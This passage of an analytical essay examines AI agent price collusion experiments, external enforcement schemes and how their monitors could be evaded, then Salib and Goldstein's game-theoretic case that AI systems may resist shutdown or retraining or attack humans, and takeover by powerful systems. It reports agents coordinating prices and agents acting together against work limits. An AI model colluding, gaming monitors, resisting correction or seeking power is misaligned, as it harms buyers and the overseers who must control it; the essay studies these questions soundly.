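The agents kept prices high partly because they feared a price war. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set prices higher by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Actual retaliation was mild. Under the prompt that led to the highest prices, an agent lowered its price by about 10 cents on average in the round after its rival cut by a dollar. A seller that measured this response would have seen little risk in cutting its price, so the agents' caution may have come partly from their training text.

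Later studies show that the result depends heavily on circumstances. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two agents built on a DeepSeek reasoning model took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion. Three agents took 208 rounds and four took 542, while groups of five did not reach it within 1,000 rounds. In the quantity-setting example, five firms would need a discount factor only modestly higher than two firms would, 0.64 instead of 0.53. The groups of five therefore probably failed because it was hard to settle on a common price without talking.

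In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a new price every round and saw their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. An auditor who examines only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the combined effect of what information agents receive and how often they revise their pricing.

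Some agents have openly agreed on prices when they could talk. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted, "my pricing coordination worked".

Outside markets, agents can also act together against a rule. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted together against the limits on their work, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

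### Rules kept outside the agents

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to govern agents without relying on their good intentions. Every agent has a public status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. A *governance graph* shows these statuses and the permitted moves between them. Each move has a trigger and can also have a penalty, a duration and a waiting time before it can happen again. Some moves let an agent return to good standing by complying.

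A public file called the manifest contains the rules in a form software can read. A program called the Oracle checks the agents' visible actions against the manifest. Another program, the Controller, changes an agent's status and imposes the penalty. Both run outside the agents and record what they do in a log that nobody can edit.

The rules follow a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom developed for human institutions. A norm specifies who must do what and under which conditions. A rule adds an "or else", the penalty for a breach, which here the graph supplies. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and written instructions give an AI agent only norms, which it may override when its goals conflict with them.

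They claim that this makes compliance each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do. But they prove only that universal compliance is an equilibrium if the sanction exceeds the largest gain from a breach. There may be other equilibria.

The sanction has to exceed the gain from a breach, and that gain can grow with the number of agents, as it did in the common-stock game of Willis and colleagues. A designer who had set the sanction for a small group would then have to set it again for a large one. Pierucci and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that their approach suits large groups because a designer needs to verify the graph only once, instead of checking how each of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 agents might interact.

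### A written ban and an enforced one

The same research group tested the idea in a companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). They used a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which two firms choose how much to make of two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. Lin and colleagues had found that language-model agents divide this market, each concentrating on the product it can make for less.

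Given the demand in Lin and colleagues' market, a firm earns 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if each firm has one product to itself and charges the monopoly price. An expected sanction of 356 per round would therefore remove the gain from dividing the market.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the six pairings matched a model with itself, and three mixed two models. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, which makes 90 runs per condition:

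- *No governance.* The agents' prompts asked them to maximise long-run profit and mentioned no rule against collusion.
- *Written ban.* The prompts also prohibited collusion, market division and artificial limits on output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms.
- *Enforced sanctions.* The Oracle watched the firms' outputs and market shares. Offenders first received a warning and then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The Controller could also suspend a firm, which prevented further breaches by forcing its output to zero. Two rounds of good conduct earned a credit that could reduce a fine.

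They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score depended on how far the firms specialised, and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive outcome.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
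| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average. It lowered the Grok-4 Fast pair's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the GPT-5 Mini pair's from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the scores of all six pairs, to between 1.53 and 2.07. If sanctions had no effect, all six scores would move in the same direction by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

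A self-interested agent would respond in this way. The ban came with a threat of monitoring, but no penalty followed, so an agent interested only in profit had no reason to comply. The text of the ban even repeated that each firm should choose the quantities that maximised its own profit. The fines changed what the agents earned. In the example with one product, a fine of 35 per cent of the cartel profit is 437.5, so the expected fine outweighs the monthly gain of 139 if the chance of detection is at least 32 per cent. With a fine of 100 per cent, a chance of about 11 per cent is enough.

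But the threat alone did not stop the firms from breaking the rule. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one penalty. In Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model, by contrast, the seller foresees the punishment and never provokes it. The agents may have responded only after being penalized, or they may have found some breaches worth the fine.

The comparison also mixes incentives with information. In the condition with sanctions, every round began with a notice that gave each firm's status and advised it to spread its output across both products. Some agents may have been following this advice rather than responding to the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test the same notices without fines, which would have separated the two effects.

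Another problem is that the Oracle punished specialisation and concentration, which the collusion score also measured, so the firms could lower their score by changing who made what, even if buyers paid as much as before. Specialisation is not always bad for buyers. Lin and colleagues' agents often each settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Given the demand in their market, this puts 85 units of each product on sale at a price of 57.50, whereas under competition there would be about 73 units of each at 63.30. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' score would count this as severe collusion, although buyers pay less than under competition and each firm mostly makes what it can make cheaply.

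The published results do not include the prices buyers paid. Total profits fell by 16 per cent with sanctions, but fines account for some of that fall. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced penalties change what agents do where a written ban does not, but weaker evidence that the penalties protect buyers.

### What the monitor can miss

The Oracle would have trouble detecting the simplest cartel. When two firms each cut their sales from 33.3 units to 25, both still have half of the market, so concentration does not change. The firms sell only one product, so specialisation cannot reveal anything. The Oracle also looks for outputs that stay similar for a long time, but in this example, two honest competitors' outputs are just as similar. Its last signal, a simultaneous change in output, could reveal the cut, unless the firms made it in small steps. To recognise the cartel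 afterwards, a monitor would need to know the approximate competitive price, which depends on the firms' costs and the buyers' demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. One condition for leniency in their experiment was that market concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, be at most 0.65. Two firms could divide the markets so that each held 77 per cent of the market for its main product, compared with 64 per cent under competition, and still meet this condition.

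*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to collude largely regardless of what their firms intend, and that their written reasoning does not reliably reveal the collusion. The paper recommends testing models in representative markets before firms are allowed to use them. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest a problem with such tests, because the same model might pass when it sees only summaries of its own profits but fail when it sees its rivals' prices.

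Competition authorities also rely on cartel members to report one another. Under a leniency scheme, the first firm to report a cartel can escape the fine, so a firm that already plans to cheat its partner has a reason to report the cartel too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) includes leniency schemes among the human methods that could be adapted for AI agents. Such a scheme would give the sellers a reason to enforce a rule they do not want. But an agent that can change its identity could escape the consequences of a report, as Idowu and colleagues recognise.

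### Who controls the enforcer

Pierucci and colleagues accept that their approach moves the alignment problem from the agents to the design of the institution. Whoever runs the Oracle and the Controller can misuse them. In the example, the two firms could together pay an enforcer up to 278 per month to ignore their cartel and still come out ahead. The buyers lose 972, so they could afford to pay more for honest enforcement, but each would rather leave the expense to the others.

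If the enforcer stopped working or changed sides, both firms would lose their reason to comply at the same time. They might not restart the cartel at once, since each would still have to trust the other to hold back. Researchers could test this by switching off only the sanctions halfway through a run. The Cournot experiment did not test adding sanctions later, because its Controller was present from the first round. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that such interventions act on collusion while it is forming, so they do not show whether the same sanctions would break up an established cartel.

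A captured institution could enforce the cartel rather than just ignore it. In Pierucci and colleagues' general model, the best outcome is the one with the highest total payoff for the players. If the buyers are not players, that outcome is the cartel. An enforcer working for the sellers could then use the same graph, log and fines against any firm that sold more than 25 units.

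## Property and contract law for AI systems that want resources

If AI systems become richer and more capable than people, an enforcer that serves the strongest party could leave people unprotected. Some writers argue that ordinary private law could still protect people, because even AI systems that care nothing for them would gain by respecting property and keeping contracts.

### Sharing a law instead of values

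In an argument from 2009, living with advanced AI systems is like choosing a country to retire to. A retiree probably cares less about what the locals believe than about low prices and some assurance that nobody will take the pension. Similarly, while AI systems are about as capable as people, the best ones to have around are productive and law-abiding. Once they far surpass people, human skills may be worth little, and people would live on what they own. People would then need the systems to respect property, but would not need to share the systems' values.

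AI systems would have their own reason to want property and contract law, because each could lose its resources to the others. If the same law prevents conflict among them and also covers people, it protects people no matter what the systems do with their resources.

It is easier to check whether an agent obeys a law than whether it does what is best by everyone's values. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers the breaks the law requires, but would struggle to tell whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everyone's values. Inspectors would have the same difficulty judging the choices of an AI system cleverer than they are.

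But the systems could respect each other's property and still take everyone else's, as many human societies have done. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why systems that fear being robbed would not rob the weak.

### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

One account of that reason starts from a group in which no agent is stronger than all the others combined:

1. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. The fighting wastes resources, and today's winners may be tomorrow's victims.
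2. The agents therefore commit themselves to side with the victim of any robbery, so that a robber faces everyone else.
3. A group that wants to rob a minority now has to recruit a majority in secret. Any agent it approaches may report the plot, and risks punishment for joining or even for keeping quiet.
4. If the plot succeeds anyway, everyone learns that a majority can rob a minority. The next plot is easier to organise because each agent expects the others to join, and any agent might be its target.

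Suppose that 100 AI systems own 100 units each and that people own 1,000 units between them. The systems seize everything people own, the fighting destroys half of it, and each system gains 5 units. Later, 90 of the systems turn on the other ten, and the fighting again destroys half of what they take. If every system is equally likely to be among the ten, each has a 10 per cent chance of losing 105 units and a 90 per cent chance of gaining about 5.8. On average, each loses 5.25 units, slightly more than the 5 it gained from people.

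This loss comes entirely from the destruction. If the second robbery destroyed nothing, the winners would gain what the losers lost, and a system with an average chance of being a victim would break even. The precedent therefore deters agents only if fighting is wasteful or they dislike risk. An agent that is sure it will always be in the majority gains from both robberies, although a plot needs a majority willing to join.

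Where the account holds, the systems share a motive to obey the law, since each fears the others and what would follow if the law broke down. Each also has a reason to enforce the law, because the others would punish any system that didn't. Hadfield and Weingast left this kind of punishment out of their boycott model.

It is hard to tell how much a shared motive to keep the law already protects minorities from being robbed. Majorities rarely rob the old or the left-handed, but compassion and conformity could explain that equally well. Hated minorities and convicted criminals are a better test, since fewer people would object to robbing them. They often fare badly, though perhaps less badly than they would without law.

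### A law that leaves people out

The most obvious objection is that the AI systems could agree on a law that protects only themselves. The fourth step works only if robbing people makes the systems expect to rob one another too. If the line between two groups is clear, the systems may see the first robbery as an exception. A clear line also makes the third step easier, because each system can guess which side the others will take without secret recruiting.

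The usual reply is that people should trade and form partnerships with many kinds of AI system, and that the same laws should apply to both, so that the two groups are hard to separate. This would make it harder for the systems to join together in excluding people, but it would not remove their motive for doing so. They could still separate the groups themselves if they stood to gain. In the boycott model, too, the standard need only serve those whose help is needed for punishment, so people would be safest while the systems still needed their help.

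The fear of robbery also disappears if the AI systems are in effect one agent. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider it plausible that millions of copies of the first highly capable system would share their goals and act as a single decision-maker. These copies would need no property law among themselves, so a case for law would have to rest on what they could gain from people.

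### Why attack pays when AI systems are property

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can predict how others will respond, and have goals somewhat different from their owners'. Under current law, such a system belongs to a company, which may switch it off or retrain it at will. The company has good reason to do so, because a system that shares 80 per cent of its goals would be much more valuable to it than one that shares 40 per cent.

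An AI system that expects a company to switch it off or give it new goals has a reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its current goals. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will help the company, so the system also has a reason to disable them. Replacing the system benefits the company but exposes everyone to the risk of a fight.

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players. To attack means to stop the other side from pursuing its goals for good, which for humans includes switching the system off or retraining it. To ignore means to leave the other side alone. The AIs' payoff comes first:

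| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking brings the AIs 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans ignore them. Humans face the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

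Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that fighting destroys resources, that striking is better than being struck, and that a fight is most destructive when both sides attack. They acknowledge that other assumptions would give a different game, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AIs with punishment, such as a fine or a prison sentence, does not deter them in this game, because a system that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing left to lose.

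### Why a right not to be harmed may not be enough

A natural remedy would be to forbid companies to delete an AI system or change its goals without its consent. Salib and Goldstein call such protections basic negative rights. Companies could still make the system work for them full time, so the choice for humans is now between exploiting it and ignoring it:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
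| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans still do best by exploiting the AIs, but the AIs now get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking, so the equilibrium is peaceful. Oddly, treating the AIs better would endanger that peace, because they could get 5,000 by attacking if humans ignored them instead of exploiting them.

It is also fragile. *T* is what a side gains by attacking an opponent that does not fight back, and *t* is the part of that gain that the new rights move from humans to AIs. The AIs obey only if *t* is more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting to ignoring only if *T* − *t* is more than 3,000, so both conditions can hold only if *T* is more than 4,000. With *T* at 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 works. Salib and Goldstein show that no transfer works with *T* at 3,999, although the original game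 is still a prisoner's dilemma.

They also doubt that the AIs would trust such rights. Every gain for the AIs is a loss for humans, who will be tempted to take the rights back. If humans expect the AIs to grow stronger, they have a further reason to strike while they still can, and the AIs can foresee this.

Both objections assume that a right takes as much from humans as it gives to an AI system. Some protections might take much less. In Filan's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib mentions that OpenAI planned to keep its retired model GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. Such storage costs almost nothing. If a similar guarantee were worth 1,100 to an AI system and reduced humans' payoff by 100, obeying and exploiting would be an equilibrium even with *T* at 3,999. But a system that wants results soon would gain little from being stored, so it is unclear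 how often such bargains exist.

### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights. An AI system might promise a new vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Today it could not enforce the deal, and its owner could lawfully take whatever it earned.

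Without a contract, such an exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because each side does best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing. With a contract, the injured side can sue. The cheat then has to pay damages as well as legal costs, and ends up with 2 instead of 5:

| | Seller does not deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer does not pay** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
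| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each side now does better by keeping its promise, whatever the other does. Both also want contract law to exist, since without it they would get 1 each.

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But ordinary contracts can still make peace worthwhile, because war happens only once and trade can continue for as long as both sides survive. At 3 units per exchange, 1,667 exchanges bring each side 5,001 units, slightly more than it would get by attacking a peaceful opponent.

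Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would in general just mean that more exchanges are needed. This is too optimistic. With a discount factor of δ per exchange, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, trade is never worth more than 3,000, however long it lasts. The patience required depends on how often the two sides trade. Few agents would be patient enough if they traded once a year, but if they traded once a day, a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 would be enough.

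Past earnings also do not help to keep the peace. After 2,000 exchanges, an agent considering an attack compares what it would seize with what it could still earn by trading. The 6,000 units it has already earned make no difference if it can keep them. Salib and Goldstein miss this in the appendix to their article, where they analyze a three-round game. Trade brings each side 4 units per round, and attacking a peaceful opponent brings 10. They find that both sides trade in every round and end up with 12. But they set the attacker's total at 10 even if it attacks in the last round, as though it had to give back its earlier earnings. If it kept the 8 units from the first two rounds, it would end up with 18 and would attack. A known last round would therefore destroy cooperation here too. In the main text, they accept that the peaceful result requires trade with no fixed end.

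### Two equilibria, and the need for trust

Even when trade is worth more than war, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Suppose that one side thinks the other will trade with probability *q*, and that trade is worth *X* if both choose it. Trading then brings *qX* on average, and attacking brings 1,000 + 4,000*q*. Trading is better if

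*q* > 1,000/(*X* − 4,000).

If *X*, each side's payoff from mutual cooperation, is 10,000, a 17 per cent chance that the other side is peaceful is enough to make cooperation rational. If *X* is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation stands out as the rational choice because its payoff is far higher than that of conflict, but this is true only in the first case.

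They suggest that the law could help create the necessary trust. Humans who gave AI systems rights early, while they could still safely exploit the systems, would be giving up something valuable. This would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise. But it would not show what they would do if they later came to see the systems as a threat.

Salib and Goldstein also cite studies that link trade with peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism more plausible. But the people studied had other reasons to avoid violence that AI systems may lack, and neither side could do without the other entirely.

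When Filan asked whether reputation could replace contracts, Salib agreed that ordinary business relies heavily on reputation. But he thought that it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that large economies also need courts. A spotless reputation would not stop an AI system's owner from emptying the system's account.

### Would rights remove the reason to deceive?

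Others have extended the proposal to AI systems that are too weak to take over but still want to escape their owners. A system that could lose everything by revealing its goals has a reason to hide them, and developers then have to watch it ever more closely. If it could own property and work for itself, it could pursue its goals openly. In the stock example, a system wants as many paper clips as possible. If it is about as capable as a person, it will get more of them by earning money and buying them than by stealing them, because if it steals, it risks being switched off.

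Supporters of property and contract rights for AI systems see these rights as an addition to technical controls, not a replacement. They also think little would be lost by granting them if AI systems turned out to share human goals, since such systems could give their earnings away.

Critics reply that rights would only change which rules an AI system has a reason to break. A system that wants to make paper clips can make more with property than without it, but it might make still more if it could also commit profitable crimes. Suppose it owns property worth 100, and a secret crime would double this but carries a 40 per cent chance of getting caught and losing everything. The crime would leave it with 120 on average, so the crime is worth the risk.

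This calculation leaves out future trade, which is where rights make a difference. If the system expects later earnings worth another 300 and would lose those too, the crime leaves it with 300 on average, while obeying leaves it with 400. Rights therefore give an agent with good prospects more to lose from crime, though they do not remove the temptation. An agent whose business is failing, or one that cannot be caught, still has little reason to obey.

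### Agents that respect only force

One critic argues that people obey the law because nearly everyone wants to fit in, and only about one person in a hundred does not care about norms at all. Most people never seriously consider theft, so they never work out whether they could get away with it. On this view, the desire to fit in also keeps police, judges and tax officials mostly honest. In a society where nobody cared about norms, norms would only be rules that someone stronger enforces, and every official could be bribed.

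Defenders of legal rights for AI systems answer that people learned to respect property and contracts because these arrangements work. Cheating spreads when people gain from it, as it did when students began having chatbots write their essays, and institutions then have to change until cheating is no longer worthwhile. Companies and states often pursue their own interests ruthlessly, but rules still restrain them to some extent. Agents without human instincts could therefore develop similar rules, because they would face similar problems.

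Self-interest may explain why agents would adopt property law and obey it while others enforce it, but it explains much less well why the enforcers would stay honest. Comparing the agents to companies does not settle the question, because companies act through employees who can refuse an order or inform the police. If a court were run entirely by self-interested agents, they would need a reason to turn down every bribe.

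### When one seizure is worth more than all later trade

All these arguments weaken as an AI system's lead grows. An agent stronger than everyone else combined can rob someone without first recruiting a majority. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for what they call high-power systems, which could defeat humanity at little risk and would gain nothing from trade.

They think that a system would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point. It would need weapons that were cheap, left valuable resources intact, and worked too fast for people to respond. People could make an attack riskier with an emergency off-switch, even one that worked only some of the time, or with a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI system took over. But a system that knew about such a device would have a reason to disable it first.

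Peace can also last as AIs grow stronger than humans, yet leave humans with little. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40 per cent from war, and prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AIs instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent, the AIs could expect 85.5 per cent from war and humans 9.5 per cent. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but it would leave humans with at most 14.5 per cent. If the AIs kept growing stronger, they could reopen the bargain and demand more each time. Critics of legal rights for AI systems call such a settlement extortion.

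Rights could even help create the lead, because a system that can earn money can buy computing power, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AI systems rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely. They would attach duties to property, such as a ban on increasing one's own capabilities without human oversight. The penalty would depend on how much a breach helped the system gain power, since the breach might not have harmed anyone yet. Penalties that were useless before can work on a system with property, because it has something to lose.

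They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, because without rights, conflict with moderately powerful systems is practically certain. But this certainty comes from their model, which defines such systems as those that gain by attacking. If developers could control a system for years without a fight, giving it property during those years might make the decisive lead come sooner.

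### Would AI systems want that much power?

Philosophers disagree about the argument that AI systems would seek such a lead because power helps with almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests this argument with a formal model. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and each choice leaves it with a different set of possible outcomes. Tarsney treats the agent's goals as chosen at random, to represent ignorance about them, and asks which choices the agent would be likely to make.

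Tarsney concludes that the argument has some truth but may predict less than people expect, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a system might have to choose between controlling a port and controlling a laboratory. Each would let it do things the other would not, so the better choice depends on its goals.

He finds the argument more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can do everything it could have done with the port or the laboratory, so absolute power is at least as good as either, whatever outcome it wants. A large lead is therefore dangerous for two reasons. Agents that have one have the least reason to respect the law, and their wish for power is the easiest to predict.

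Tarsney assumes an agent that always maximises its expected success. He does not claim that AI systems will be dangerous, and he leaves open whether developers will find it hard to train unwanted tendencies out of them.

### What people could still sell

Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. They could sell land and other resources, but once the AI systems had bought these, people would have only their labour left to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this labour could remain valuable even if AI systems became better at every task, because of comparative advantage.

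One example is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI system that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers if doing so itself would use computing time it needed for mathematics.

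This works only if the AI system is limited by a resource that people don't need. Computer chips would qualify, because people can live without them, but energy would not. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system short of energy would do better to maintain its own computers and take the energy that keeps people alive. They hope that more capable systems would find new sources of energy and run short of chips instead.

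Even where comparative advantage holds, it shows only that trade brings some gain, which may be smaller than the gain from robbery. Suppose a woman owns a solar farm whose output is worth 10 a day to an AI system. She also does maintenance that saves the system 12 a day, and it pays her 11, so it gains 1 a day from the trade. If it seized the farm and she died, it would lose that 1 and gain 10. Trade would be the better choice only if the expense of the seizure, or a penalty for it, outweighed the difference. Wages may also change too quickly for people to retrain, although AI systems that wanted human workers would have a reason to help them learn.

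### Taking property by lawful means

If AI systems could change the law, a majority might be able to take a minority's property legally by passing a law that allowed it. According to the argument from precedent, this would breach the original agreement, which was meant to stop some agents from dominating others. But a change in the law can be much less visible than a robbery.

Suppose everyone pays a yearly tax of 5 per cent on their wealth. AI systems that earn 20 per cent a year would still grow richer. People who earn 2 per cent and spend nothing would lose 3 per cent a year, or half their wealth in about 23 years. Because the tax does not single out a group, the systems have little reason to fear that they will be targeted next.

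Salib and Goldstein suggest banning AI systems from investing in political influence, but take no firm position on whether they should vote. They point out that immigrants and foreign companies often have secure contracts without a vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of their trade. This offers some reassurance to AI systems living under human law. It would reassure people living under laws made by AI systems only if trade with them were still worth keeping. A ban on political spending would also last only as long as someone could enforce it.

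### Building obedience in

According to Salib and Goldstein, *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes training AI agents to want to obey the law. Salib and Goldstein prefer external incentives, under which an AI system that breaks the law can be sued and lose money or freedoms.

Training AI systems to follow the law, if it worked, would cover the cases where self-interest fails. Like the agent that has internalised its quota, a law-following system would not need the threat of a sanction. It would leave people's property alone even if it were strong enough to take everything and had no use for their labour. But a system trained only to obey the law would also obey one that ruined people, and someone would still have to decide what the law should be.

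As with the quota, it is hard to tell such a system from one that obeys out of self-interest, and the difference may appear only once the system has a decisive lead. Critics of legal rights for AI systems also argue that if developers could reliably make a system unwilling to commit crimes, they could presumably make it unwilling to own property too, and it would not need rights to keep it peaceful. Rights would matter most for systems whose training had failed, and those systems would need their own reasons to obey the law.
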